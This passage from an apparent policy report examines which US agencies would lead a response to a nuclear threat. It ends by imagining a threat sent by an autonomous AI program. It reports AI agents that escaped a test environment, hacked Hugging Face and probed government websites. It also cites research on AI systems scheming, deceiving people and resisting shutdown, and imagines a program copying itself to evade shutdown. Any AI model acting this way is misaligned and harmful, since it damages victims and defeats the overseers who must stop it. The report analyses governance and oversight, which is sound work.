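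The department's after-action summary found that this new official could be very useful for coordination, but that the limits of the role were unclear. It called for a clearer division of responsibilities among the Principal Federal Official, the head of the FBI field office and FEMA's senior people in the region. Each of them could claim to speak for the federal government about some part of the incident.

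The other problem was conflicting radiation data. Local, state and federal agencies took their own readings and used different computer models to predict where the wind would carry the material. Officials deciding which streets to close got maps that did not match, and they could not easily tell whether conditions had changed or the agencies had used different models.

This was partly a scientific problem, since predictions made in the first hour rest on guesses about the bomb. It was also a problem of command, because nobody had the authority to say which map everyone would use. In 2004, the Department of Homeland Security set up a center to produce a single federal prediction of how hazardous material would spread through the air. That should stop two federal agencies from giving a mayor different maps, though a state health department may still prefer its own.

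TOPOFF 4 repeated the dirty bomb scenario in October 2007, this time in Guam; Portland, Oregon; and Phoenix, so a territory and two states needed radiological help in the same week. By then, Hurricane Katrina had already tested the Principal Federal Official role much harder than either exercise did.

### The Principal Federal Official

Under the National Response Plan of 2004, this official could not direct the incident command at the scene, the Federal Coordinating Officer, the senior federal law-enforcement official or anyone else from another federal agency or a state. The position grew out of the coordinating job that HSPD-5 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, although its description resembled what everyone at the 1986 meeting had asked for.

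Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. The next day, Secretary Michael Chertoff named Michael Brown, the head of FEMA, as Principal Federal Official. Brown disliked the arrangement and later told the Senate that he had gone directly to the White House for help instead of through Chertoff.

A deeper flaw was that the Principal Federal Official had no legal power over the Federal Coordinating Officers, although most people thought the position outranked theirs. Each affected state had a Federal Coordinating Officer, who held FEMA's authority to assign work to other agencies and commit federal money. Nelson's colleagues had noticed the same problem at FBI headquarters 19 years earlier, when they kept asking who could direct the response and who could pay for it.

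On September 9, Chertoff replaced Brown with Thad Allen, a Coast Guard vice admiral. The department later made Allen the Federal Coordinating Officer as well, so he held both the title and the powers of the disaster law. GAO concluded in 2006 that neither the Secretary nor his representatives had filled the central leadership role when it was most needed. It called on the government to define leadership roles and lines of authority before the next catastrophe.

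Congress instead restricted the position of Principal Federal Official. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 wrote the plan's limits into law, so no Secretary could give a Principal Federal Official command over the FBI's senior official or a Federal Coordinating Officer. Starting with the 2008 budget, Congress also barred the department from paying for the position in any disaster or emergency declared under the Stafford Act, and it repeated the ban in later years. Under such a ban, the Secretary could have sent a Principal Federal Official to the port city on Tuesday but would have had to stop paying for the position once the President declared an emergency.

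Brown's failure during Katrina is weak evidence against naming one person in charge, because he had a title without the powers to match. Allen eventually had both, and many people thought the response improved under him. But when he took charge, the worst of the emergency in New Orleans was over and thousands of troops had arrived. The two men also differed, so nobody can separate the effect of Allen's powers from the effects of these other factors.

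In 2010, Allen became National Incident Commander for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. For a spill that serious, federal law lets the President direct all federal, state and private efforts to remove the oil, so the person in charge had unusually strong legal backing. Louisiana's governor still fought publicly with federal officials for weeks over whether to build sand barriers off the coast, but the law meant that someone could eventually decide the matter.

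### One commander or unity of effort

Good evidence from inside the government supports having a single commander. The officials who met in 1986 agreed that one person had to be in charge, even though their agencies had strong reasons to protect their own roles. Duncan watched skilled people negotiate their way through a simulated nuclear emergency and concluded that they might not manage it next time. If the response depends on agreement between agencies, two that disagree with six hours left may spend several of those hours negotiating.

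Defenders of unity of effort reply that the separate powers exist for good reasons and would still exist after the President named a commander. Soldiers would still need the same approvals before searching a building, and the governor would still decide whether to evacuate. An appointee who arrived in the port city on Wednesday would know less about the case than the FBI commander and less about the city than the mayor, and both would have to stop work to brief the appointee.

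They can also point out that in Mighty Derringer, good will got the people at the site through a change of leadership that came without warning. A formal commander might have given worse orders than the ones these people worked out by talking, particularly on technical questions that few senior officials understand.

The two sides disagree partly because they have areas of different sizes in mind. The case for one commander is very strong right beside the device, where only a few people are involved, a mistake could destroy a city, and two teams following different instructions are more dangerous than one team following a mediocre plan. Federal agencies can solve this problem without Congress by agreeing in advance who commands during each phase, as Duncan proposed. The public documents don't show whether they have done so.

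In the overall federal response, a presidential appointee could help resolve disputes between federal agencies. If the FBI and FEMA both wanted the same NEST team, the appointee could decide within minutes, provided the President had told the cabinet to go along. That would be better than sending the dispute up two chains of command to the White House. The arrangement would work much better if the President chose the appointee before the crisis and the agencies practiced with that person. PDD-39's roster was a sensible step in that direction.

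The case for a single federal commander is weakest at the scale of the whole city, where the most important dispute may be between the federal government and the governor. Naming a federal lead would help by giving the governor one person to deal with instead of five, but that person still could not cancel an evacuation. Congress could try to create that power, as it did for oil spills, but a bomb threat may not allow the weeks of argument that an oil spill does. Many people would also object to letting a federal official withhold news of a bomb from a city's residents.

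### What a rehearsal can't test

Exercises can't settle this dispute because their designers remove much of the difficulty. In TOPOFF 2, participants knew the outline of the attacks beforehand. GAO found that crisis exercises in the late 1990s always ended with the tactical teams succeeding, and that none began with a surprise attack. Mighty Derringer was unusual in simulating the city's destruction, but the controllers had scheduled the explosion and carried it out after the specialists had already succeeded.

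Conflicts between people are also milder in exercises. Duncan suspected that Mighty Derringer produced few serious quarrels because the people representing state and local governments did not press their demands very hard. A real governor with 12 hours to clear a city would press harder, and officials in a real incident might have family in the evacuation zone.

Exercises are better at finding gaps in a command structure than at showing that it works. Participants are rested, on good terms, and have weeks of notice, so if they still can't say who commands beside the device, the structure has a real gap. If they finish without a dispute, the reason may be these favorable conditions rather than the plan. The annual Prominent Hunt exercise, for example, starts after the detonation, so it doesn't test how officials would settle a dispute over whether to warn the city.

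The U.S. command structure has never faced a terrorist nuclear detonation or a confirmed terrorist nuclear device. Richelson counts more than 100 nuclear extortion threats and incidents that NEST evaluated between 1974 and 1996, about a dozen of which led to a deployment. By 1996, the team could send up to 600 people, but it had never sent more than 45 to a real incident, a group small enough for everyone to know who was in charge.

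## Who would lead if the threatener were a software system

In the exercises, the terrorists were always people. Suppose instead that the email to the governor came from a software threatener, an AI system that makes and pursues the threat without anyone telling it to. A person who uses an AI system to write a threat is not a software threatener, because that person is still an ordinary suspect.

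Congress and the agencies wrote the rules on nuclear threats with human attackers in mind. Who would lead if a software system made the threat must therefore be inferred from the published wording, which government lawyers might read differently.

### Opening a case without a suspect

The FBI could start investigating before it knew whether a person or a program had sent the threatening email. Under the Attorney General's 2008 guidelines for the bureau, agents can open an investigation if a federal crime may have taken place, even if they have no suspect. They would have to trace the email to find out what wrote it, because a threat to blow up a city looks the same either way.

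In July 2026, the FBI learned of a much less serious incident caused by software. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, programs that can make decisions and carry out complicated tasks with little or no human supervision. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. According to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI did not realize its own software was responsible until after someone alerted the FBI. The two companies first discussed it on or around July 20. OpenAI said there were "several inaccuracies" in this account but did not identify them.

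An investigator would therefore have had little reason to look for anything but a human hacker for about a week. The sender in the port city allows only 48 hours. If identifying the software also took about a week, the deadline would pass while officials were still treating the sender as a person, and the FBI would lead under the ordinary rules.

The policy of presuming terrorism leads to the same conclusion. The email's demand for a prisoner's release looks like an attempt to coerce the government, and it is up to the Attorney General to rule terrorism out. Discovering that a program had written the email would not be enough to rule it out, because someone might have set the program up to do so.

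### Whether software can be an offender

Section 831, the main statute on nuclear threats, applies to "whoever" makes one. Under the general definition in 1 USC 1, "person" and "whoever" include corporations, partnerships and similar bodies as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. Software is not on the list. The word "include" leaves some room for additions, but everything listed is a human being or an organization of human beings, and a court can't imprison a program. Courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

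American courts do not appear to have convicted a program of any crime, and the nearest rulings come from other fields. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be the inventor on a patent because patent law requires a human inventor. The ruling is weak evidence about criminal law because the patent statute uses the narrower word "individual".

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, took a broader view in 2006. It treated computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and said they could not legally be agents. Calling a product an "agent" does not make a company responsible for it in the way an employer is responsible for an employee.

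### Who might be liable instead

The easiest person to convict would be someone who told the system to make the threat. Under 18 USC 2(b), anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if he did it himself is punishable as though he had done it. He could not avoid liability by arguing that the software generated the wording.

It would be harder to convict a developer who had no such plan. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, repeatedly refers to "knowing" or "intentional" conduct. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), former Justice Department official Kiran Raj noted that nothing indicated the AI companies had told their agents to enter other networks. He thought that even if an agent acted intentionally, prosecutors would struggle to attribute its intention to the company. But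 Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thought the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that had tested its agents recklessly.

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that one such provision of the hacking law, 18 USC 1030(a)(5)(B), might apply to a company that deliberately disabled an AI system's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. Prosecutors would need to prove only recklessness about the damage, but they would still have to prove that the defendant entered the computer intentionally, which Raj thought would be hard.

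A prosecution for the threat itself would face a similar problem. The Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that a person who makes a threat must at least have recklessly disregarded the risk that others would see it as threatening violence. A developer who never knew the email existed was not reckless about its wording, though he may have been reckless in letting the system run.

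The company operating the system would be in a much worse legal position once it knew about the threat. Suppose an engineer there finds the threatening email in the system's records at noon, and her manager keeps the system running to avoid losing a customer. Prosecutors could argue that the company was responsible for every message the system sent after noon. They could charge the company as well as the manager, because "whoever" in federal criminal statutes includes corporations.

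If the system pays a man to leave the metal case in the shipping container, and he knows that the case holds radioactive material and that the plan is to hurt people, he has committed a serious crime. But a conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and a program probably doesn't count as a person. Aiding and abetting normally requires that somebody else committed the crime, so prosecutors might have to rely on what the man did or caused on his own.

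The law on less serious cases is no more settled. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the hacking law, Federal Trade Commission rules or new legislation against AI companies, and finds that existing law might not give a clear answer. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, another leading AI developer, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open question.

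Even if prosecutors never charged anyone, the FBI would have to find out whether there was a device in the port. While discussing how to use the bureau's resources in hacking cases, FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that it needed to pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act." Taken literally, that test would leave the FBI with nobody to pursue after a threat that no human intended, but Patel could hardly apply it to a possible bomb.

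### How the 2023 annex would apply

If investigators came to suspect software, officials would have to decide where the case belonged in FEMA's table of lead agencies. The most natural reading of the annex gives these results:

| What officials conclude | Who leads on the effects | Who leads the investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They don't yet know what sent the threat | Probably FEMA | FBI |
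| A person used the system to make the threat | FEMA | FBI |
| The system acted alone, and they classify the incident as intentional | FEMA | FBI |
| The system acted alone, and they classify the incident as inadvertent | Usually the agency that owns or licenses the material | FBI, if it suspects a crime |
| The system interfered with an American nuclear weapon still in custody | The department with custody | FBI, if it suspects a crime |
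| A foreign state used the system in an act of nuclear war | Outside the annex | Outside the annex |

The third and fourth rows describe the same events and differ only in how officials classify them. FEMA's examples of intentional incidents are terrorism and other criminal acts, while its examples of accidental ones include transport accidents, lost radioactive sources and natural disasters that damage a nuclear facility. A program carrying out a plan that nobody gave it doesn't closely match either set of examples, and the table doesn't specify whose intention counts.

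The developer's lawyers would have good reason to call the incident an accident. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies had described the 2026 break-ins as unintended results of testing. By that reasoning, the system in the port-city case is faulty equipment, and the agency responsible for the material should lead the response to the effects.

Suppose the metal case holds a radioactive source that went missing from a hospital. Three agencies could claim the lead on its effects. If the incident is an accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission leads because the source is licensed. If nobody can identify the source's owner, the Energy Department probably leads because it handles inadvertent incidents with lost or orphaned material. But if terrorists use orphaned material, the annex puts FEMA and its parent department in charge.

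An incident is better read as intentional if something is deliberately working toward the harm, whether or not it is human. The reasons for putting FEMA in charge after an attack, including the risk of a second one, would apply equally in the port city if a program had sent the email. A system pursuing a demand might move on to a second city when the first search fails, unlike a faulty valve. Officials could classify the incident this way without asking a court to decide whether software has intentions.

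Treating the incident as an accident works better when there is no threat or demand. If a program that helps run a nuclear plant made a harmful change to the plant's settings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would already know the plant and its operator. Classifying the incident as an attack might add secrecy and another lead agency with little benefit. The FBI could still investigate whether someone had tampered with the program.

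FEMA's usual test of who owns or regulates the source of an incident wouldn't put an AI agency in charge. No federal agency licenses AI systems as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The choice therefore depends on the nuclear material. If the threat is a bluff, there is no material, and the FBI and FEMA are the only obvious candidates. The annex also allows the President to assign a lead agency himself.

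An American nuclear weapon would be a special case, though none of the 2026 incidents came close to involving one. If software interfered with a weapon in a military storage building, the Defense Department would lead because it would still have custody. FEMA's definition of a nuclear device makes this less certain, because it depends on control, and a weapon could be in the department's custody but out of its control. The department would probably keep the lead, since its people would be guarding the building and would know what was inside. A separate presidential directive on the command, control, safety and security of nuclear weapons, PPD-35, may assign the responsibility more precisely.

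If a foreign government were behind the system, the annex might not apply, because it does not address acts of nuclear war. The President would then decide how to respond, and the armed forces would probably have the largest role. FEMA could still help survivors, because its powers under the Stafford Act do not come from the annex.

It would be less clear who leads if the threat came by email. Section 831 covers threats from abroad, so the FBI would treat the email as a crime until someone showed that a government had sent it. Even then, a government's threat against a city would not necessarily start a war, and the President might want the FBI to keep looking for the device.

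### Adding the rules for cyber incidents

A software threatener would have to run on somebody's computers, perhaps without the owner's permission. That would trigger a second set of federal rules, President Obama's PPD-41 of July 2016, which divides the federal response to cyber incidents among several agencies. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI and a joint task force, leads the "threat response", which includes investigating the attack and stopping the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security leads the "asset response", which means helping victims protect and repair their systems. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now does most of this work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, and a federal agency whose network is affected manages the effects on its own work.

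It is less certain that PPD-41 still applied unchanged in late 2026, because Trump ordered a review of response policies in March 2025 that could have led him to amend or replace it.

The cyber rules and the nuclear plan would fit together fairly well, because both put the FBI in charge of finding the attacker and Homeland Security in charge of helping those affected. If agents traced the email to a program running on a university's computers two states away, the FBI would try to stop the program and lead the search for the device in the port. CISA would help the university secure its network, while FEMA would help the governor prepare to shelter people near the harbor.

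The FBI's cyber agents and its specialists in weapons of mass destruction might disagree about what to do first, but the FBI Director oversees both and could decide. The Secretary of Homeland Security could likewise settle disputes between CISA and FEMA. If the tasks were split among more departments, such disputes would go to the White House more often.

The rules fit less well at the next level up. For a significant cyber incident, agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which is easy to confuse with the Unified Coordination Group that meets after a disaster. A nuclear threat from software might require both groups and the FBI's crisis team at headquarters. All three would need the same officials, and someone would have to decide which group settled a question that concerned all three groups.

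Neither set of rules would put the FBI in command of the university. If the university's managers wanted to shut the computers down immediately, but agents wanted them left on for another hour to trace the program's other connections, the FBI would need the university's agreement or a court order to keep them running.

### Who took charge in 2026

The AI agent incidents in 2026 show which officials acted when software from an American company did something that might have been a crime if a person had done it. None of the incidents was a nuclear threat, and the known harm was far smaller.

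The companies did much of the early investigating themselves. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began reviewing its own systems' behavior and found more incidents. By late September, it had notified "dozens" of organizations, including governments and universities, and expected the review to take months, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*.

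On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used public information on federal websites run by the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in unexpected ways. OpenAI had found no sign that the models had reached nonpublic SEC information or changed the SEC's systems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, outside researchers Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported a failed attempt to hack an Education Department website. They also found that agents had probed sites belonging to the White House, five states, and several other federal departments and agencies, including the Justice Department, which would lead an investigation. They found no case in their data of an agent getting information that was not already public.

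The public record of the federal response is patchy:

| Federal body | When it learned | What it did or said publicly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FBI | In July, before OpenAI knew its agent had broken into Hugging Face | Declined to comment. It had not announced an investigation by September 24 |
| SEC | OpenAI notified it in the weeks before the press reports | Was in contact with OpenAI and knew of no unauthorized access to nonpublic information |
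| Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau | OpenAI notified it in the same period | Said the information was publicly available |
| Education Department | Exact date not public | Reviewed its systems and found no evidence of any effect |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports the three departments' responses. The agents had been active on these sites over the summer, so at least some agencies heard about the activity from the company weeks or months later. Each department then seems to have dealt mainly with its own website, much as PPD-41 would suggest for a minor incident.

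No federal agency had publicly taken charge of the whole matter by late September. The FBI often doesn't announce its investigations, so its silence is only weak evidence that it wasn't investigating. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Senator Josh Hawley had opened a congressional inquiry, which allowed him to question the companies and agencies but not to direct the response to an incident.

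State officials took some of the most visible legal action. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the company from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that its testing practices are a public nuisance and asking a judge to order the company to change them and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

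Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The case may help establish what developers owe the public, but a lawsuit filed four months after the event assigns blame and has little to do with leading a response.

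This record is a poor guide to who would lead in the port city, because a nuclear threat would trigger the FBI's credibility evaluation and a set of agreed roles, while no comparable public procedure seems to have governed the agent incidents. It is better evidence of how officials might get information. Officials learned much of what they knew about those incidents from the developer, and in a nuclear threat the FBI might likewise depend on a company to establish that software was responsible. The company would be both a source of expert help and a possible defendant.

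### The Super Intelligence Force and the channel to China

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. A few days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allowed. The group's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the federal personnel agency, and it reports to the President and his chief of staff. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and system failures, and recommend ways to improve the government's response, including under existing powers.

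The White House has published few details, but press reports describe a charter. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days to report on AI risks, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The group is to examine risks to areas including energy, transport, emergency services and the water supply, and to consider whether AI labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. Such a rule could matter more in the port city than the choice of lead agency, because the FBI might hear from the developer on Tuesday instead of a week later.

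The Force's stated job is to coordinate, and, as El Cronista noted, Trump did not indicate in his announcement what authority it would have. Clayton would have a good case for attending the White House meetings on an AI threat, because his office already has the intelligence role under PPD-41 and he would know whom to call at the companies. But nothing published so far would let him give orders to the FBI on-scene commander or take over FEMA's work. Trump could give him a larger role during a crisis, though not the Attorney General's statutory responsibility for investigating terrorism.

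On September 25, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel doesn't determine which American agency leads, but the President could use it to help find out whether China was behind a system that had threatened an American city. He would have to judge whether to believe the answer. If Beijing denied involvement and offered records showing that the program had escaped from a private company, the FBI would have a new lead to check, and the case would look less like an act of war and more like a crime.

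## Whether an FBI-led command could manage such a threat

The rules would probably leave the FBI in the lead if a program sent the email, but its command posts might still work badly against one. Suppose the same email reaches the governor's office at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, with the same demand and 48-hour deadline. This time, an engineer at an AI company tells the FBI at 8 p.m. that day that she has found the email in her company's records. One of the company's AI agents wrote it while working for a university two states away, on computers the university rents from a cloud company. No one told the agent to write the email or can explain its demand.

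Nothing like this is known to have happened. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found most components of a loss of control over AI only weakly plausible, but argued for continued research.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at RAND, a research organization, that are the closest thing to a rehearsal. Current and former officials and outside analysts played the senior members of the National Security Council. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and were spreading through computers worldwide. The scenario had no nuclear device and went much further than an email to a governor. The exercises are better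 evidence of what officials would ask for than of what a program could do.

### The harbor and the data center

The metal case, if there is one, is still in one place, so the on-scene commander at the port can have agents watch the storage yard, call in bomb technicians and work with the fire chief as before. But the program is in a data center elsewhere. Agents from another field office would go there, and they would answer to that office's special agent in charge, so the port commander could not give them orders.

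By 10 p.m., say, the cloud company is ready to shut the program down. The port commander wants it left running, because the program may have hired a man to sit beside the case and act if its messages stop. Her counterpart at the data center fears that the program will copy itself elsewhere if left running. Both work for the FBI Director, who can decide between them. If one of them worked for CISA instead, the dispute might have to go to the White House.

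One commander can therefore still run the search for the device, but someone at FBI headquarters would have to decide on the shutdown. The crisis team there mainly advises and coordinates, so the Director or a deputy would need to take charge personally.

The strain would be greater if the program had copies in ten states, but that is conjecture. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the government's standards institute (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA), advises companies to restrict the channels through which an agent could copy an AI model. The agencies apparently take the possibility seriously, but their advice doesn't show that a program has ever copied itself to escape the police.

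### What arrest and punishment can still do

The FBI can't arrest a program, and much of its usual leverage over an extortionist depends on his fearing prison, getting tired, or having a relative who might talk him out of it. The rogue AI agents in the RAND scenario did not communicate, and the players said they would need to understand the agents' motivations better before they could talk to them. The program in the port city at least sends email, so the FBI's negotiators could ask it to prove that it has a device. They would want the company's engineer to help interpret the replies.

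Threatening to shut the program down might make matters worse. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing such incidents, points to research in which AI systems schemed, deceived people or resisted shutdown. Nobody knows whether a program would do the same if an FBI negotiator threatened it.

The policy of making no concessions would lose some of its purpose, because refusing this program's demands may not deter the next program. The policy would still deter people, but if the government freed prisoners when a program demanded it and not when a person did, the next human blackmailer would claim to be a program.

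Punishment can also influence the people around the program, such as the man beside the case and the company's managers. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, warned AI companies about products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Such a warning may make companies more careful beforehand, but a prosecution that takes months can't stop a program by Thursday morning.

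### Networks the command posts depend on

The command posts share tips, maps and requests over computer networks. In one of the four RAND exercises, players pointed out that officials would need another trusted way to talk, because the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The agents in that scenario had spread far enough to make this likely, but the port-city email alone is no reason to think the program can read the FBI's messages.

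A more likely problem is that the government may be using the AI model that wrote the threat. In May 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Suppose a military adviser in the JOC uses one of these systems to summarize reports, and it runs on the model that wrote the email. This copy of the model isn't necessarily dangerous, but the commander might reasonably not want it to process her plans. The FBI can remove the model from its own computers but can only ask the Defense and Energy Departments to remove it from theirs.

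National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the federal guide advises companies to have people verify key facts about an incident and to cross-check them with AI models from a different family. A command post could do the same.

The JOC would still work fairly well if officials stopped trusting their networks, because it puts senior people from each agency in one room. The Coast Guard officer can confirm a request by asking the FBI agent across the table. But the governor's staff and the teams in Washington are elsewhere. If the JOC received an email in the governor's name announcing an evacuation, someone would have to call the governor's office on a number they already knew, or drive there, to confirm it.

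### The people who can turn it off

The people who can stop the program all work outside the federal government. The developer may be able to cut off access to the model, the cloud company can turn off the computers, and the university can close its account. The FBI can ask any of them to act, and all three would have good reasons to help. Federal law also lets a communications provider give the government a customer's messages without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death requires the disclosure.

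If a company refused to help, the FBI would need a court order, which the company could fight. In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead terrorist's phone. Apple fought the order for six weeks, until the FBI found another way in. A judge might move much faster with a city at risk, but the case never settled how far a court can go in making a technology company help.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would give the government a more direct power. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a developer to slow, restrict or shut down a system. The Secretary would first have to determine that a serious incident had occurred, such as the system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or pursuing a goal its developer never intended.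 The developer would carry out the order, because the bill would not give the department direct access to the developer's servers.

This power would be useful in the port city, but it could also start a new dispute. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but Anadolu's account of the bill mentions no duty to consult the Attorney General. Homeland Security could order the program shut down while the FBI was still using the program's messages to trace the man beside the case.

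The bill might not cover the program. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems that required more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A model from a smaller company, or one that anyone can download and run, could fall outside it. The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, so it might not have covered the event that prompted it, the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill was still in a House committee in late November 2026.

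Even if the bill applied, a company could defy an emergency order and pay the fine. The maximum is $20 million a day, or about $40 million for the whole 48 hours. Most companies would have much stronger reasons to comply, such as not wanting to be responsible for a destroyed city.

If the computers are abroad, a domestic court order or shutdown power may be of little use. The FBI would have to ask the host country's police for help, and the President might have to ask its government. Players in all four RAND exercises wanted a back channel to China for this kind of emergency. The channel the United States announced in September 2026 may partly meet that need, but the United States can't use it to force China to turn anything off.

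### Clearance before the deadline

A program might react to a news report or a closed account within seconds, much faster than officials in Washington can clear a statement or approve a request for help. Participants in a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop on AI incidents for more than 400 people warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

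But events in the port still happen at an ordinary pace. Somebody has to drive the truck that moves the case, and it takes 12 hours to empty the districts near the harbor. The governor and the FBI commander would have about as long to argue over an evacuation as they did with a human sender. They would have much less time to approve a reply to the program, or to approve shutting it down if it began copying itself.

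The Attorney General could settle some of this beforehand. On Tuesday night, for instance, he could tell the cloud company that the FBI wanted the program left running but would not object if the company cut it off the moment it tried to leave the data center. The Justice Department has already written a similar exception into the rules for its new AI task force. Prosecutors who must normally notify the task force about a case can skip that step when there is an imminent threat to public safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

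A company's late report could delay the response more than any approval in Washington. The engineer called quickly, 14 hours after the email arrived. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, her company would have 15 days to report the incident. A separate federal rule on cyber incidents would generally give critical infrastructure companies 72 hours, but it was still under White House review in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A company could meet either deadline and still report after the bomb was due to go off.

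### Reasons to keep the FBI in the lead

If there is a device, somebody had to get the material, load it and drive it to the port, because a program can't do that itself. Even people who thought they were delivering machine parts would leave bank records, phone records and camera footage, and the FBI is good at tracing people through such evidence. Investigators could sensibly start with the program's payments, since the federal guide lists unauthorized financial transactions among the things such a program might do.

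The bureau also has experience getting court approval quickly. In 2021, a judge let it remove malicious code from hundreds of privately owned computers, mostly without the owners' prior knowledge. CISA has no comparable power to search a company's machines.

This advantage might shrink as investigators learned more. A search warrant normally requires probable cause to believe that agents will find evidence of a crime. If investigators established that the program had acted entirely alone, a lawyer for the cloud company could argue that nobody had committed one. The FBI would probably still get into the data center, because it could cite other possible crimes, such as theft of the material, and police can sometimes enter without a warrant to save lives. Military help under section 831 has the same weakness, because a program may not be able to violate that section.

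Experience with extortion would help too. Ransomware cases, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, may be better preparation than kidnappings, because in them the FBI often can't reach the criminals and has to work through a company that would rather keep the matter quiet.

The RAND exercises also support having investigators in charge early on. Players wanted very different responses depending on whether China, terrorists or a rogue agent had carried out the attack, and some of those responses were incompatible. For example, they thought it would be very hard to mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking for its help in locking down networks. In the port city scenario, the President would need to know who or what sent the email before choosing between such options, and the FBI is responsible for finding out.

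### Reasons to doubt it

The FBI's work is mostly aimed at people who break the law. In October 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in the Justice Department, with the FBI as a member. Its founding memo is about misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations, and individuals or companies engaged in unlawful conduct, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). President Trump has argued that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors who misuse AI, as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Neither the memo's focus nor Trump's argument applies to a case in which nobody misused AI.

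This could affect decisions as well as paperwork. An agency used to building cases might leave the program running for another hour to find out who was behind it, even though nobody was. The FBI's defenders could reply that the running program may be the only way to find the device, so waiting is sometimes right for reasons unrelated to a trial. Both motives are plausible, and it would be hard to tell on Tuesday night which one explained the decision.

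The company is also a possible defendant, so its staff could be slow to talk. The National Law Review's article on the federal guide reasonably advises companies to consider putting incident investigations under a lawyer's direction, to keep their legal protections. In the port city, the engineer's answers to the FBI at 9 p.m. could therefore go through a lawyer. She might speak more freely to a technical agency that could not prosecute her employer.

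Critics can also point to the FBI's limited knowledge of AI, but every agency has that problem. The RAND players noted that AI talent was concentrated in private companies and that the government would depend on network owners for information about an agent's behavior. The National Security Agency (NSA) may know more than the FBI about computer networks, but the developer's engineers would know this model best.

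The FBI has no command over the military or the companies, and no other agency has command over all of them. Even the President would need legal authority to give a cloud company a binding order.

### What the published proposals say about a lead

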